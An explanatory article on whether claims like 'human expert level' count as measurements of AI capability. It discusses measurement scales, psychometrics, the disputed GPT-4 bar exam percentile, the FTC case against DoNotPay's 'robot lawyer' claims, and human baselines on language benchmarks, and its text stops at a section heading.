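# Whether claims such as "human expert level" are measurements of AI capability

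## What makes a comparison a measurement

Companies, researchers and journalists often describe an artificial intelligence (AI) system by ranking it against people or an earlier system, or by stating the size of the difference. Such a claim reports a measurement if somebody gave both sides the same test, counted some result, and recorded enough detail for others to repeat the comparison. Some claims are worded like measurements but don't meet these conditions.

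"PhD-level" compares a system to a kind of person without specifying a task, test or number. "Four times more accurate than doctors" includes a number and a profession, but not which doctors or what they were judged on. "Three times the compute" compares amounts of arithmetic, which engineers can count in operations, so the multiple has a plain meaning once somebody names the earlier system and says what the count includes. These phrases sound equally exact in a headline, but they differ in how much the speaker left out and in whether the thing compared can be three or four times as great as something else.

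### The parts of a checkable comparison

Written out in full, a comparison that a stranger could check has this form:

> System S, in configuration c, against reference group R, on tasks T, under conditions K, by statistic m, with uncertainty u.

The configuration is the exact version of the model together with its harness, the software that supplies tools, memory, prompts and retries. The reference group is the people or systems the model is compared with, and the human baseline is the score that a stated group of people got on the same test. Conditions include the time limit, the aids available and what the participants stood to gain. The statistic is the figure computed from the results, such as a mean or a median, and the uncertainty is how much that figure might change with a different sample of tasks or people. If a speaker leaves out a part that is needed to check the claim, that part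 is a missing criterion. The attribute can also be missing, as in "better than ornithologists", which doesn't specify at what.

Suppose a company sells a program called Wren that names birds in photographs. According to its test report, Wren 2 named the species correctly in 81% of 400 photographs of European warblers, with one query per photograph and no web search. Twelve museum ornithologists averaged 74% on the same photographs, with thirty seconds per photograph and no field guide. The difference is 7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2 to 12. This comparison is checkable because a rival could repeat it and get a different answer. Each row below removes one part of the comparison.

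| Part removed | Sentence that remains | What could be true all the same |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | "Wren beats ornithologists on warbler photographs, 81% to 74%." | Wren searched the web for copies of the photographs, or made ten guesses and a grader counted the best. |
| Reference group | "Wren names warblers better than people do, 81% to 74%." | The people were visitors to the company's stand at a trade fair. |
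| Tasks | "Wren identifies birds better than ornithologists." | Every photograph was a sharp portrait, and nobody tried birds in flight. |
| Conditions | "Ornithologists managed only 74% on the same photographs." | At work they take several minutes and carry a guide. |
| Statistic | "Wren outperforms ornithologists on warbler photographs." | Wren beats the average of the twelve and loses to five of them. |
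| Uncertainty | "Wren scored 81%, ornithologists 74%." | The test had 40 photographs, and another 40 might reverse the order. |

Every sentence in the middle column would be acceptable in a press release, though each leaves out part of the comparison. That is fine when hearers would all supply the same missing part. A family that has watched both children swim, for example, knows what "she's the better swimmer" covers. But if hearers would supply different parts, the company and its critic can both be right about different claims, and no test will settle their disagreement.

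### What the numbers allow

A claim can include every necessary part and still draw conclusions that its number doesn't support. The standard explanation comes from the Harvard psychophysicist S. S. Stevens. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had spent seven years on whether human sensation can be measured, and its 19 members were no closer to agreement at the end. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) attributed the deadlock to the meaning of the word "measurement". He defined it broadly as "the assignment of numerals to objects or events according to rules" and sorted the rules into four types of scale.

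The types differ in how far one can renumber the objects without losing information. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) applies the scheme to AI, and the last column of the table gives examples from that paper.

| Scale | Renumbering that loses nothing | What carries meaning | Everyday example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any exchange of one label for another | Same or different | Football players' numbers | Type of model architecture |
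| Ordinal | Any that keeps the order | Also more or less | Hardness of minerals | Rank on a leaderboard |
| Interval | x′ = ax + b, with a above 0 | Also differences | Temperature in Celsius | A hypothetical ability score from a statistical model of test answers |
| Ratio | x′ = ax, with a above 0 | Also ratios | Length | Training time, energy use, number of parameters |

The ratio of two temperatures depends on where the scale puts its zero. If the air warms from 10°C to 20°C, the Celsius number doubles. In Fahrenheit the same air goes from 50 to 68, a ratio of 1.36. In kelvins, which start at absolute zero, it goes from about 283 to about 293, a rise of some 3.5%. So 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C; the Celsius number doubles only because of where that scale arbitrarily puts its zero. Equal differences, however, stay equal when the scale changes. The step from 10°C to 20°C equals the step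 from 20°C to 30°C, and in Fahrenheit both steps are 18 degrees. When a change of scale turns every x into ax + b, the constant b cancels out of any difference but stays in a ratio, so (ax₁ + b)/(ax₂ + b) equals x₁/x₂ only if b is zero or the two temperatures are the same.

On an ordinal scale, even averages are unreliable, because the numbers show only the order of the grades. For example, a judge might grade three essays from each of two systems on a five-step scale, giving system A 3, 3, 3 and system B 1, 1, 5. A has the higher mean, 3 against 2.3. But the judge could just as well have labeled the top grade 10, and then B would have the higher mean, 4 against 3. The medians are 3 for A and 1 for B, and A's stays higher under any renumbering that keeps the grades in order.

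"Twice as capable" needs a ratio scale of capability, with a zero that is not arbitrary. Benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule) do not obviously supply one. A count of correct answers has a true zero, and a system with 80 right out of 100 has twice as many right as a system with 40, but that is a ratio of answers, not of capability. If the stronger system also solved all 40 questions that the weaker one solved, removing those 40 from the test leaves scores of 40 and 0, and the ratio becomes undefined although neither system has changed. *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces a later version of Stevens's table, which classes raw scores as ordinal, along with the hardness of minerals and street numbers.

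Stevens conceded that psychologists took means of ordinal data all the time, often with fruitful results. Velleman and Wilkinson went further. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, they object to software that uses Stevens's four types to guide an analysis, and argue that this use ignores decades of work on how people analyse data. On this view, averaging scores on a leaderboard is not a serious fault. Even if they are right, it is still reasonable to check whether a multiple in a headline would hold if the test had easier questions or a different zero point.

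### A place among people, or a standard met

Two kinds of test score are easily confused. A norm-referenced score ranks a test-taker against others, usually as a percentile. Someone at the 90th percentile did better than about 90% of the group. A criterion-referenced score records whether the test-taker met a fixed standard, as in a driving test, where a learner passes or fails regardless of how other learners drove.

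A percentile changes when the comparison group changes, even if the performance does not, so the same answers can rank high among people resitting an exam and in the middle among people who passed the first time. Stevens classed percentiles as ordinal statistics, and equal gains in score do not always produce equal gains in percentile. Where scores are close together, a couple more correct answers can raise a candidate by ten percentile points, while near the top they may not change the percentile at all. A criterion-referenced score does not depend on the group, but someone has to choose the cutoff and may choose it badly.

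"Expert level" might mean that a system scored as well as some experts did, or that its work meets the standard required of expert work. A system can meet the first definition without meeting the second when the experts themselves do badly on the test. Wren scored 81%, higher than twelve ornithologists who had thirty seconds and no book. A conservation survey that required at least 95% accuracy would reject both Wren's identifications and those the ornithologists made under these conditions.

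### From a score to an ability

A score on 400 photographs is of interest mainly as evidence of an ability. Construct validity, a term from psychometrics (the study of psychological testing), is the degree to which a test score reflects the ability that the testers say it measures. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, researchers usually check it by predicting which results should correlate if several tests all reflect the same underlying attribute, and then seeing whether they do. A good statistical fit within one questionnaire is only a start, because it doesn't establish what the questionnaire measures.

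*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis, applied the idea to language models. Kearns points out that users care whether a system can do mathematics, not how it scores on any particular mathematics benchmark. The thesis used a large sample of results from a public leaderboard to compare several ways of extracting a few general abilities from many scores. The kind of statistical model that psychologists use for human abilities produced a dominant factor that looked very much like a stand-in for the language model's size. Kearns's own method, which lets size influence ability and ability influence scores, fitted the data better and predicted scores on held-out benchmarks more accurately.

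This weakens a common argument for benchmarks, that scores on many of them rise together and so must reflect something general. The scores may rise together because bigger models do better at nearly everything. They may still be informative, since bigger models may well be more able, which is roughly what Kearns's method assumes. Leaked test answers would be a worse common cause, because they would raise scores without raising ability.

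A test that compares a system with people has to reflect the ability in both, and evidence that it does so for one doesn't show that it does so for the other. Examiners can infer a good deal from a written exam because people who can recall and apply the rules on paper usually have some other skills as well. Researchers have to check separately whether this also holds for a program that learned from an enormous quantity of text.

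Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, a paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning, give a further reason for caution. Most AI evaluations report an average, they observe, and thereby adopt classical test theory, the oldest model in psychometrics. That model treats each observed score φ as a true score θ plus a random error ε, which averages out to zero and has nothing to do with how able the test-taker is. Jo and Wilson think this tolerable for people and wrong for current AI systems, whose scores shift systematically with the wording of a question, the settings of the model and the surrounding context. For a single question i they write

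φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

where s(xᵢ) is the shift due to the phrasing and format of the question, r(h) the shift due to settings such as how much randomness the model uses when it picks words, and g(c) the shift due to context such as standing instructions. Only the last term is noise. Running the same test a thousand times in one configuration shrinks ε and leaves the other shifts where they were. So the configuration and the conditions belong in the claim itself, and a narrow error bar cannot replace them.

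### Rival accounts of measurement

Whether a claim such as "human expert level" is a measurement depends on what measurement is, and philosophers still disagree about that. Their answers lead to quite different readings of the word "capability".

The strictest answer comes from the American physicist Percy Bridgman, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) quotes as writing in 1927 that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". Taken strictly, this makes length measured by ruler and length measured by timing electromagnetic pulses two concepts. Bridgman wanted physicists to confirm by experiment that the two agree before using one name for both in a new domain. An operationalist about AI would likewise treat capability on one benchmark and capability on another as separate concepts, and would say that "PhD-level" means nothing until someone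 lists the operations it stands for. Comparative claims would still be possible, but only narrow ones. The drawback is that a test then measures its concept by definition, so it can never turn out to be a bad measure. A company that defends its benchmark by defining capability as the score therefore has no grounds for advertising what the score predicts about anyone's job.

Representational theorists have a stricter definition, which David Krantz and colleagues set out at length in 1971. They hold that to measure is to map relations among objects onto relations among numbers, and that the objects' behavior determines the type of scale. Rods have lengths on a ratio scale, for example, because laying rods end to end works like adding numbers. Stevens only partly shared this view. In 1946 he explained scales by a match between numerals and what experimenters can do with objects. According to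 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later denied that numbers need to mirror any such structure and judged a scale by its usefulness.

For AI, the representational theorist starts from the relation "at least as capable as" and checks whether it puts systems in order. Perrier doubts that it always will, since one system may beat another on some tasks and lose on the rest. Suppose that, from best to worst, three systems rank X, Y, Z on coding, Y, Z, X on law, and Z, X, Y on chemistry. Then X beats Y on two of the three subjects, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two, so counting subjects puts them in a cycle. An average across the subjects would still produce a ranking, but it would depend as much on the weights and the scoring as on the systems. On this account, "more capable on tasks T" often has a truth value, but "more capable" may have none when no tasks are named.

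Psychometricians of the latent-trait school go about it the other way round. They suppose that an ability exists behind the answers, derive what the answers should then look like, and reject the model if the data disagree. Their method is item response theory, and its simplest version is the Rasch model, in which

log(P / (1 − P)) = θ − b

Here P is the probability of a correct answer, θ the ability of the test-taker and b the difficulty of the question. The zero of θ is arbitrary, so "twice the ability" has no meaning on this scale either. But if two systems differ in θ by about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, the stronger has double the odds of success on every question. It succeeds 67% of the time on a question that the weaker system gets right half the time, and about 95% of the time on one that the weaker gets right 90% of the time. This is a sound claim if the model fits, but a more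 modest one than "twice as capable". Ability estimates also depend on the choice of model. Jo and Wilson note that once questions may differ in how sharply they separate strong test-takers from weak ones, two systems with identical accuracy can receive different ability estimates.

Joel Michell, a psychologist at the University of Sydney, argues that psychologists built instruments without ever investigating whether attributes such as intelligence are quantities. In *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology* (1997), he defines measurement as physicists do, as finding the ratio of a magnitude to a unit of the same attribute. Such ratios exist only if the attribute has a structure in which any two unequal magnitudes differ by a third magnitude and the order in which magnitudes are added doesn't affect the sum. Whether an attribute has that structure is an empirical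 question. Length has it, and one can check part of this with straight rods. For temperature and density the evidence is wholly indirect, and Michell accepts it. He blames psychologists' failure to investigate on Stevens's definition, under which assigning numerals by any rule counts as measurement. Of 44 psychology books that he found in one university library, 39 defined measurement much as Stevens did, and none came close to the physicists' definition. Shalizi, in *Measurement in Psychology*, a review of Michell's book of that name, notes that Stevens's definition makes social security numbers "measurements" of people.

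Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, agree that this criticism applies to classical test theory, which defines the true score as the average over endless imaginary retests, so that no data could contradict the theory. But they deny that it applies to item response theory, whose users routinely test their models and reject those that fit badly. Such a test can examine the assumption that the ability is a quantity only together with other assumptions, for instance that a single ability drives all the answers. Borsboom and Mellenbergh reply that scientists never test any hypothesis alone.

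The concession matters for AI because, if Jo and Wilson are right that nearly all AI evaluations average their scores as classical test theory does, then nearly all of them rely on a method that both Michell's defenders and his critics regard as undefended.

Michell also favours a test that anyone could try on a table of benchmark results. It assumes that success depends on a system's ability plus the easiness of a set of tasks. For systems A, B and C and task sets X, Y and Z, this assumption implies a rule. If A does at least as well on Y as B does on X, and B does at least as well on Z as C does on Y, then A must do at least as well on Z as C does on X. With lowercase letters for the abilities and easiness values, the two conditions are a + y ≥ b + x and b + z ≥ c + y. Adding them and cancelling b and y from both sides gives a + z ≥ c + x. If real systems break the rule more than chance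 would explain, their results can't be explained by adding one ability number per system to one easiness number per task set. If they follow it, "more capable by this much" gains some support. Borsboom and Mellenbergh would add that real answers are noisy, so the test has to allow for error, and that the Rasch model is already a probabilistic version of it.

Objections to comparative claims are strongest when the claim states a multiple, such as "twice as good", or names an ability without naming a test. None of the parties would object to a claim such as "81% against 74% on these photographs".

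### A proposal for AI

Perrier proposes that AI researchers combine several of these traditions, using physical standards for hardware and energy, psychometric models for behaviour, and representational theory to decide when a number counts as a measurement. On realism, Perrier provisionally sides with the latent-trait school, assuming that AI systems have stable attributes to see whether measurements based on that assumption are consistent and predictive.

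The most usable part of Perrier's proposal is a rule that anyone who reports a measurement should also state four things: the set of objects and the relations among them; the numbers used and their structure; the function that assigns numbers to objects; and the transformations that preserve the numbers' meaning. Perrier presents this as a sketch and does not apply it to a real benchmark.

The Wren comparison has all four items, though none of them covers uncertainty. The objects are the program and twelve ornithologists, ordered by how many of the 400 photographs each named correctly. The function counts the correct answers, giving a number from 0 to 400. The permitted transformations are multiplications by a positive constant, such as the one that converts 324 photographs to 81%. If the company shortened its claim to "better at identifying birds", the objects would have to be ordered by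 skill with any bird, in any light, by sight or by song. Nobody has established that order, so there is nothing yet for a function to preserve, and the 81% measures only performance on the 400 photographs.

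## "As good as a lawyer": the bar exam percentile and the "robot lawyer"

In March 2023 OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 and announced that it had passed a simulated version of the bar exam, the test American law graduates take for a licence to practise, "with a score around the top 10% of test takers". The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists the score as 298 out of 400, roughly the 90th percentile. The previous model, GPT-3.5, scored 213, roughly the 10th percentile. GPT-4's percentile has not held up since then, although its score mostly has.

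The exam was the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use. Half of its 400 points come from 200 multiple-choice questions. The other half come from six essays and two longer written exercises based on materials in the exam booklet. GPT-4 scored 158 on the multiple-choice half and 140 on the written half. Most states that use the exam pass candidates who reach 270.

### Where the 90th percentile came from

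The formula for a percentile, a norm-referenced score, is:

> percentile of score s in group R = 100 × (members of R who scored below s) ÷ (all members of R)

GPT-4 got 5 out of 5 on the Advanced Placement biology exam, which American school pupils take. OpenAI plotted this at the 85th percentile, because 15% of pupils also get a 5. OpenAI called its percentiles conservative because it reported the bottom of the range where many people tie. That convention deals with ties, but it doesn't correct for a badly chosen R.

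OpenAI explained which score distribution it had used for most exams. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) went through the report's references and found no such explanation for the bar exam. The most likely source of the percentile is a footnote in a draft paper by Katz, Bommarito and Gao, who had run the simulated exam with Pablo Arredondo. They remarked in passing that GPT-4's score approached the 90th percentile on a chart "from a recent exam administration".

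The organisation that writes the exam does not publish percentiles, so candidates who want one use old charts from Illinois. Illinois ran a similar exam until 2019 and released a percentile chart for each sitting. On the February 2019 chart, a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile.

But people who failed in July try again in February. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 candidates were repeating the exam and 284 were taking it for the first time. Repeaters also do worse. In Illinois in February 2023, 35% of them passed, compared with 62% of first-timers. The median score on the Illinois charts was about 264 in February and about 282 in July. So OpenAI's figure compared GPT-4 with a group in which most people had probably failed the exam before.

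### The same score in four groups

Martínez recalculated the percentile for three other groups. He took the first figure from the July chart, where a score of 298 falls at about the 68th percentile.

July candidates include repeaters too, about 23% of them nationally, and these score some 16 points below first-timers on the multiple-choice half. Nobody publishes the distribution for first-timers alone, so Martínez estimated one. He assumed that scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve). First-timers average 143.8 on multiple choice, and the examiners scale the essays to match, which gives a mean of 287.6 for the whole exam. For the spread he used

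σ = (x − μ) / z

where μ is the mean, x the pass mark, and z the number of standard deviations from the mean at which a normal curve has the observed share of failures below it. The pass mark and pass rate came from New York, the state with the most candidates. The percentiles in his tables imply a σ of about 35 points. GPT-4 was 10.4 points above the mean, or about 0.3 standard deviations, and about 62% of a normal distribution lies below that point.

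The last group is people who passed. Take 100 typical first-timers. GPT-4 outscores 62 of them, but 31 of those 62 scored below 270 and failed. With the failures gone, 69 people remain and GPT-4 outscores 31 of them, or 45%. GPT-4 has dropped from the top tenth to slightly below the middle. (The paper's abstract has 48th instead of 45th. That is the table's value for a score of 300, two points more than GPT-4 got.)

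| Reference group | Whole exam (298) | Multiple choice (158) | Essays (140) |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | about 95th | about 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The essay column matters most for any comparison with lawyers, since writing is closer to their work than answering multiple-choice questions. Its 15th percentile figure is also the roughest estimate in the table. Martínez calculated it by excluding everyone who scored below 135 on the essays, as if they had all failed the exam. But someone who scored 130 on the essays and 145 on multiple choice would pass with 275 points. He concedes that the assumption is implausible and expects the errors on the two halves of the exam to cancel out on average.

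The right row depends on the claim it has to support. Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* quotes Martínez as preferring a comparison with first-time test takers, or with those who passed if the percentile is supposed to compare GPT-4 with an actual lawyer. OpenAI wrote only "test takers", which includes February candidates, so its claim is roughly true on the February chart, but hardly any reader would have guessed that group. Even the row for those who passed is an imperfect stand-in for lawyers, because it describes people who had just studied for this exam, and a lawyer twenty years into practice might well score lower.

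In Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), the two lead researchers, Katz and Bommarito, reject the criticism and call the 90th percentile conservative. They say they had thrown out GPT-4's high essay scores and had used results from before the Covid-19 pandemic, which by anecdotal accounts set law students back. Neither reason supports using the February chart. The July chart also dates from before the pandemic, so the pandemic argument applies equally to both. Higher essay scores would raise GPT-4's total, but it would have needed about 320 points, 22 more than it got, to reach the 90th percentile among July candidates. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Reuters.

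GPT-4 still improved on GPT-3.5. OpenAI reported a jump from the 10th percentile to the 90th. Martínez estimates a jump from the 1st to the 68th among July candidates, a stronger group against which GPT-3.5 also ranks lower. He considers that at least arguably as impressive.

### How firm the score is

The percentiles above all assume that GPT-4's score of 298 is correct. Martínez checked the multiple-choice half by running the official questions through GPT-4 fifty times, with different prompts and randomness settings. It got 75.6% right, almost exactly the 75.7% that Katz and colleagues had reported.

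He then varied the prompt more widely. Accuracy was 70.9% when the prompt simply asked the model to answer the question, and 79.5% when it included instructions tailored to the exam and several worked examples. Those results correspond to about 150 and 164 points on the exam's scale, or the 70th and 95th percentiles among July candidates. Among those who passed, the gap is wider, from the 48th percentile to the 82nd. Changing the prompt therefore moved the multiple-choice percentile about as much as changing the reference group did.

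The evidence for the essay score is weaker. Official graders work from a detailed scoring guide, train for the task, and first grade 30 practice essays blind until they agree. Katz and colleagues, who were trained lawyers, graded the essays themselves, knowing GPT-4 had written them. They compared the essays with "representative good answers" from Maryland, which doesn't disclose the marks those answers received. They also gave blinded samples to independent lawyers, whose marks matched or exceeded their own, but these lawyers apparently had no scoring guide or bar-grading training either. According to Martínez, if the essay score were 9 points too high, GPT-4 would fall to the 31st percentile on essays among July candidates.

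"GPT-4 passed the bar exam" is a much safer claim because it compares the score with a set pass mark. GPT-4's score of 298 is 28 points above the usual pass mark, so only very large grading errors would overturn the claim. Katz and colleagues base their published conclusion on this comparison, reporting a score of about 297, which is above the pass mark in every state that uses the exam.

The claim became stronger in university notices. The Illinois Institute of Technology's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam*, a notice from the university where Katz teaches, credits GPT-4 with performing complex legal tasks "on par with or better than humans". It adds that GPT-4 scored "75 percent on the bar exam", enough for the 90th percentile. The 75% appears to be the share of multiple-choice questions it got right, while the 90th percentile is for the whole exam. A nearly identical notice from Bucerius Law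 School, a German partner, gives "top 15%" instead of the 90th percentile.

### From the exam to legal work

Even a correct percentile would only describe performance on an exam, and Martínez gives several reasons to doubt that the exam measures competence as a lawyer. Its questions cover general principles, not the law of any actual state. Practicing law doesn't involve answering multiple-choice questions. Candidates also gain nothing by scoring far above the pass mark, so many presumably stop studying once they expect to pass, which makes a high percentile easier to reach than on an admissions exam where every point counts.

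The test conditions also differed. People sit the exam without books, while GPT-4 had absorbed an enormous quantity of text in training, so in Martínez's view it was effectively taking an open-book exam. That text might have included the exam questions. OpenAI did not disclose its training data, and *Caveat Lector* (2024), a critique of language models in legal practice, argues that nobody can assess the significance of the result without it. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), which trained models further for the multiple-choice half of the exam, first tested whether they already knew the questions, but could not guarantee that they had never seen them.

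States use the bar exam to decide who may practise law, so defenders can argue that it is odd to dismiss the exam when a machine passes. *Caveat Lector* partly agrees, calling GPT-4's performance "unquestionably impressive" because the exam requires memos on complicated legal situations. But nearly everyone states license has also spent years at law school, while a program has only the exam result.

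GPT-4 is now several generations old, and we can infer little about the models of 2025 and 2026 from its score of 298. The choice of comparison group would matter less for a stronger model, because the groups' percentiles are closer together near the top. A score of 350 is at or above the 99th percentile in two of Martínez's four groups and at the 96th and 94th in the others, so a model with that score would be in the top tenth of all four. Even a higher score on the same exam would not settle whether the model could do a lawyer's job.

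### The robot lawyer

DoNotPay, which sold an online subscription for consumer and legal problems, called its service "the world's first robot lawyer" and said it could sue anyone "at the press of a button". The company did not base this claim on an exam. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal law against deceptive business practices, announced a case against DoNotPay in September 2024 and finalised it in January 2025.

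The FTC's *Complaint* quotes DoNotPay's advertising. The company charged subscribers $36 every two months and offered them "ironclad" demand letters, "perfectly valid legal documents", and papers for small claims court. It advertised an "AI lawyer" that would add the relevant state law to a letter about defamation. Its website also carried a quotation, credited to the *Los Angeles Times*, that what the robot lawyer could do was "astonishingly similar" to what human lawyers do. A high-school student had written it for a section of the newspaper's website where young people publish their work. Gizmodo reports that DoNotPay planned to use the service in a courtroom but dropped the plan in early 2023 after threats from state bar associations.

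According to the FTC, subscribers got a more limited service. A victim of assault who chose "Sue Now" had to enter a short phrase describing the incident. If the victim entered further questions or concerns, the chatbot gave the same irrelevant reply about saving personal details. The service then produced a half-page letter that included the phrase, demanded money, and warned about the cost of losing in court. Some subscribers complained that the service had ignored important legal issues and produced documents they could not use.

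The FTC alleged in its complaint that DoNotPay never tested whether its legal features worked like a human lawyer. It said that DoNotPay's employees had not checked the quality and accuracy of most of the documents and advice, and that the company had hired no attorneys to do so. It also alleged that the company had not trained any of its technology on a comprehensive, current body of American law. DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court has ruled on them.

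The service used a connection to OpenAI's ChatGPT, but GPT-4's bar result could have provided little evidence for the "robot lawyer" claim. Katz and colleagues tested a model with prompts written for the exam, while DoNotPay sold a different configuration, in which customers typed a few words into the company's own chatbot. Drafting a demand letter that holds up in a real dispute is also a different task from answering exam questions.

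### Evidence before the claim

The FTC's main charge was that DoNotPay's claim was false or misleading, or that the company lacked adequate evidence when it made the claim, so the FTC did not have to show that the service was worse than a lawyer. The second alternative comes from an older rule, which the FTC (1984) set out in a policy statement on advertising. Anyone who makes an objective claim about a product must have a reasonable basis for it before publishing. The FTC reasoned that an objective claim implies that the advertiser has grounds for it. Buyers would rely on the claim less if they knew the advertiser had no such grounds, so an unsupported claim deceives them even if it happens to be true.

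How much evidence counts as reasonable depends on the kind of claim, the product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and how much evidence experts in the field would expect. An advertiser who writes "tests prove" must have the tests. Evidence found later does not excuse an advertiser who lacked it when making the claim, though the FTC may consider it when deciding whether to bring a case or how broad an order to seek.

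The FTC's *Decision and Order* bars DoNotPay from claiming that its service operates like a human lawyer unless it already has competent and reliable evidence. The same rule applies to any claim about the "relative or absolute performance" of a product that is supposed to provide a professional service, including medicine, accounting and translation. That covers claims that a product performs like a professional in the field. Qualified people must have produced and evaluated the evidence objectively, using methods that the profession accepts as reliable. For five years, DoNotPay must keep everything it relied on and any test results that contradict the claim. The FTC (2025) announced that the company also had to pay $193,000 and write to people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023.

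The order binds only DoNotPay, normally for 20 years, and does not require it to measure anything. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, had asked for compulsory audits. In its letters to commenters, the FTC (2025) declined because the case was about DoNotPay's claims about its product, and the order already required evidence for those. DoNotPay can therefore comply either by testing its service or by no longer comparing it to a lawyer.

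The order also doesn't specify what the test must contain. A good test might give the same hundred disputes to the service and to practising consumer lawyers, and have other lawyers grade the letters without knowing who wrote them. A company might instead cite a bar exam score, since that is the profession's own test, but every objection to GPT-4's percentile as a measure of legal work would apply to that score too.

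Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, supported the case but warned against reading too much into it. He wrote that the commission was holding an AI company to the standards of honesty that apply in every industry, and that Congress had given the commission no power to regulate AI as such. He doubted that protecting lawyers' monopoly would serve the public if someone built a system that gave accurate legal advice, or honestly advertised one that did less.

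That second possibility fits much of what DoNotPay sold. Many people with a parking ticket would never hire a lawyer, so the useful comparison may be with people who write the letter themselves. DoNotPay chose lawyers as the reference group, and by the FTC's account it had no results to compare with anyone's. OpenAI's claim was easier to correct because it included a score on a known exam, and Martínez could replace the reference group using public data and a few assumptions. A critic of DoNotPay's claim would first have had to test the product.

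## The "human" line on a benchmark chart: SuperGLUE and ARC-AGI

Thousands of law graduates sit the bar exam every year, so Martínez could choose from several real populations when he recalculated GPT-4's percentile. Most AI benchmarks have no such population. Benchmark builders who want a human comparison have to hire people to take the test and combine their answers into a single score. Charts of AI progress show this human baseline as a horizontal line, and once a model scores above it, someone will call the model superhuman. The height of the line depends on whom the builders hired and how they combined the answers.

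### Language tests that models beat early

GLUE (2018) and its harder successor SuperGLUE (2019) are collections of English reading tasks that researchers used to compare language models before chatbots became common. A typical question asks whether one sentence follows from another. SQuAD consists of questions about Wikipedia articles, which the reader answers by marking part of the text. By 2023 the human baseline ranked 23rd on the GLUE leaderboard, 8th on SuperGLUE and 30th on SQuAD 2.0.

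In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) looked up where these human scores came from. The table shows four of SuperGLUE's ten tasks, with the highest score among the five leading systems on each.

| Task | Who the people were | What they answered | How their answers became a score | Human | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE: does one text follow from another? | Hired workers who got at least 65% on 20 practice examples | 500 of 3,000 questions | Majority of five | 93.6 | 96.0 |
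| BoolQ: yes/no questions about a passage | Crowd workers at or above the median in training | 100 questions, 3% of the test set | Majority of five | 89.0 | 92.4 |
| MultiRC: which answers about a paragraph are right? | Four native speakers | All 166 items | Majority vote | 81.8 | 89.6 |
| WiC: does a word mean the same in two sentences? | People who were not dictionary editors | 300 of 1,400 questions | Average of individual scores | 80.0 | 77.7 |

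To beat the human figure on WiC, a system only has to outperform a typical individual, but on RTE and BoolQ it has to outperform the majority vote of five people. If five people are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is right 94% of the time. Real people tend to get the same questions wrong, so the gain is usually smaller.

Other choices lowered the human line. Workers on ReCoRD, another SuperGLUE task, earned an average of $3.60 an hour, against $23.75 on BoolQ, and the best system scored almost five points higher than they did. For the first version of SQuAD, researchers paid workers $9 an hour and advised them to finish five questions in two minutes. They then took one worker's answer as the human prediction and graded it against the other workers' answers, so two careful readers who marked slightly different stretches of text could produce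 a "human error". The best systems scored 8.3 points higher than that human baseline.

The people also answered far fewer questions than the systems did on almost every SuperGLUE task. On BoolQ the gap in scores is 3.4 points, but a score of 89% on 100 questions has a 95% margin of error of about six points either way, so the people might have come out ahead on another hundred questions.

The answer keys contain mistakes too. One BoolQ passage describes shower gel as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the key marks "yes" as the correct answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. For a MultiRC question about what changes an object's motion, the key marks "Mass of the object" as correct and "The object's mass" as incorrect. A careful reader loses points on such items, but a system trained on many similar ones can learn the key's patterns. In one SuperGLUE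 task, Tedeschi and colleagues found that the key mostly marks a statement as true if the passage contains the same words, and as false if those words follow a phrase like "don't think". However, they looked for errors only in tasks where the human score was suspiciously low, and did not measure how common the errors were.

"What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?" concluded that there was no real evidence that language models were superhuman, and that nobody could claim the opposite either. That is a fair verdict on the benchmarks, although using majority votes and screening the workers favoured the humans. The systems tested were specialised programs, and models have improved enormously since 2023. Running a current model on SuperGLUE would settle little, because the last few points depend partly on mistakes in the answer key.

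### When people disagree with the key

For *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (2025), Ying, Collins and colleagues collected human answers to nine benchmarks of social and common-sense judgement, covering topics such as irony, dark humour and whether an act is morally permissible. They drew 30 questions from each benchmark and recruited 117 people online at $15 an hour, who gave 2,685 responses, or about ten per question. Participants moved a slider from 0 to 100 for each option, rather than picking one, and then rated their own confidence.

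On average, people agreed with the official answers 69.7% of the time. Agreement reached 88% on simple ethical questions but was 45%, worse than guessing, on a task about whether a remark is supportive. In that task, participants gave the sentence "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" an average of 69 out of 100 for supportiveness, but the answer key labels it unsupportive.

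A model that scored 95% on these nine benchmarks would be about 25 points above the human line, but it would disagree with people quite often, because people disagree with the answer key. Ying and colleagues therefore separate "human-level", which means matching human accuracy, from "human-like", which means giving the answers people give, with similar errors and doubts. They deliberately chose subjective tasks, so the 69.7% figure is weak evidence about answer keys in mathematics or programming.

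They also exempt some benchmarks from their advice, including ARC-AGI, which they describe as testing abstract reasoning at the level of the best human experts. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs ARC-AGI, advertises it as easy for ordinary people. The human data offer some support for both descriptions.

### Three human levels from one panel

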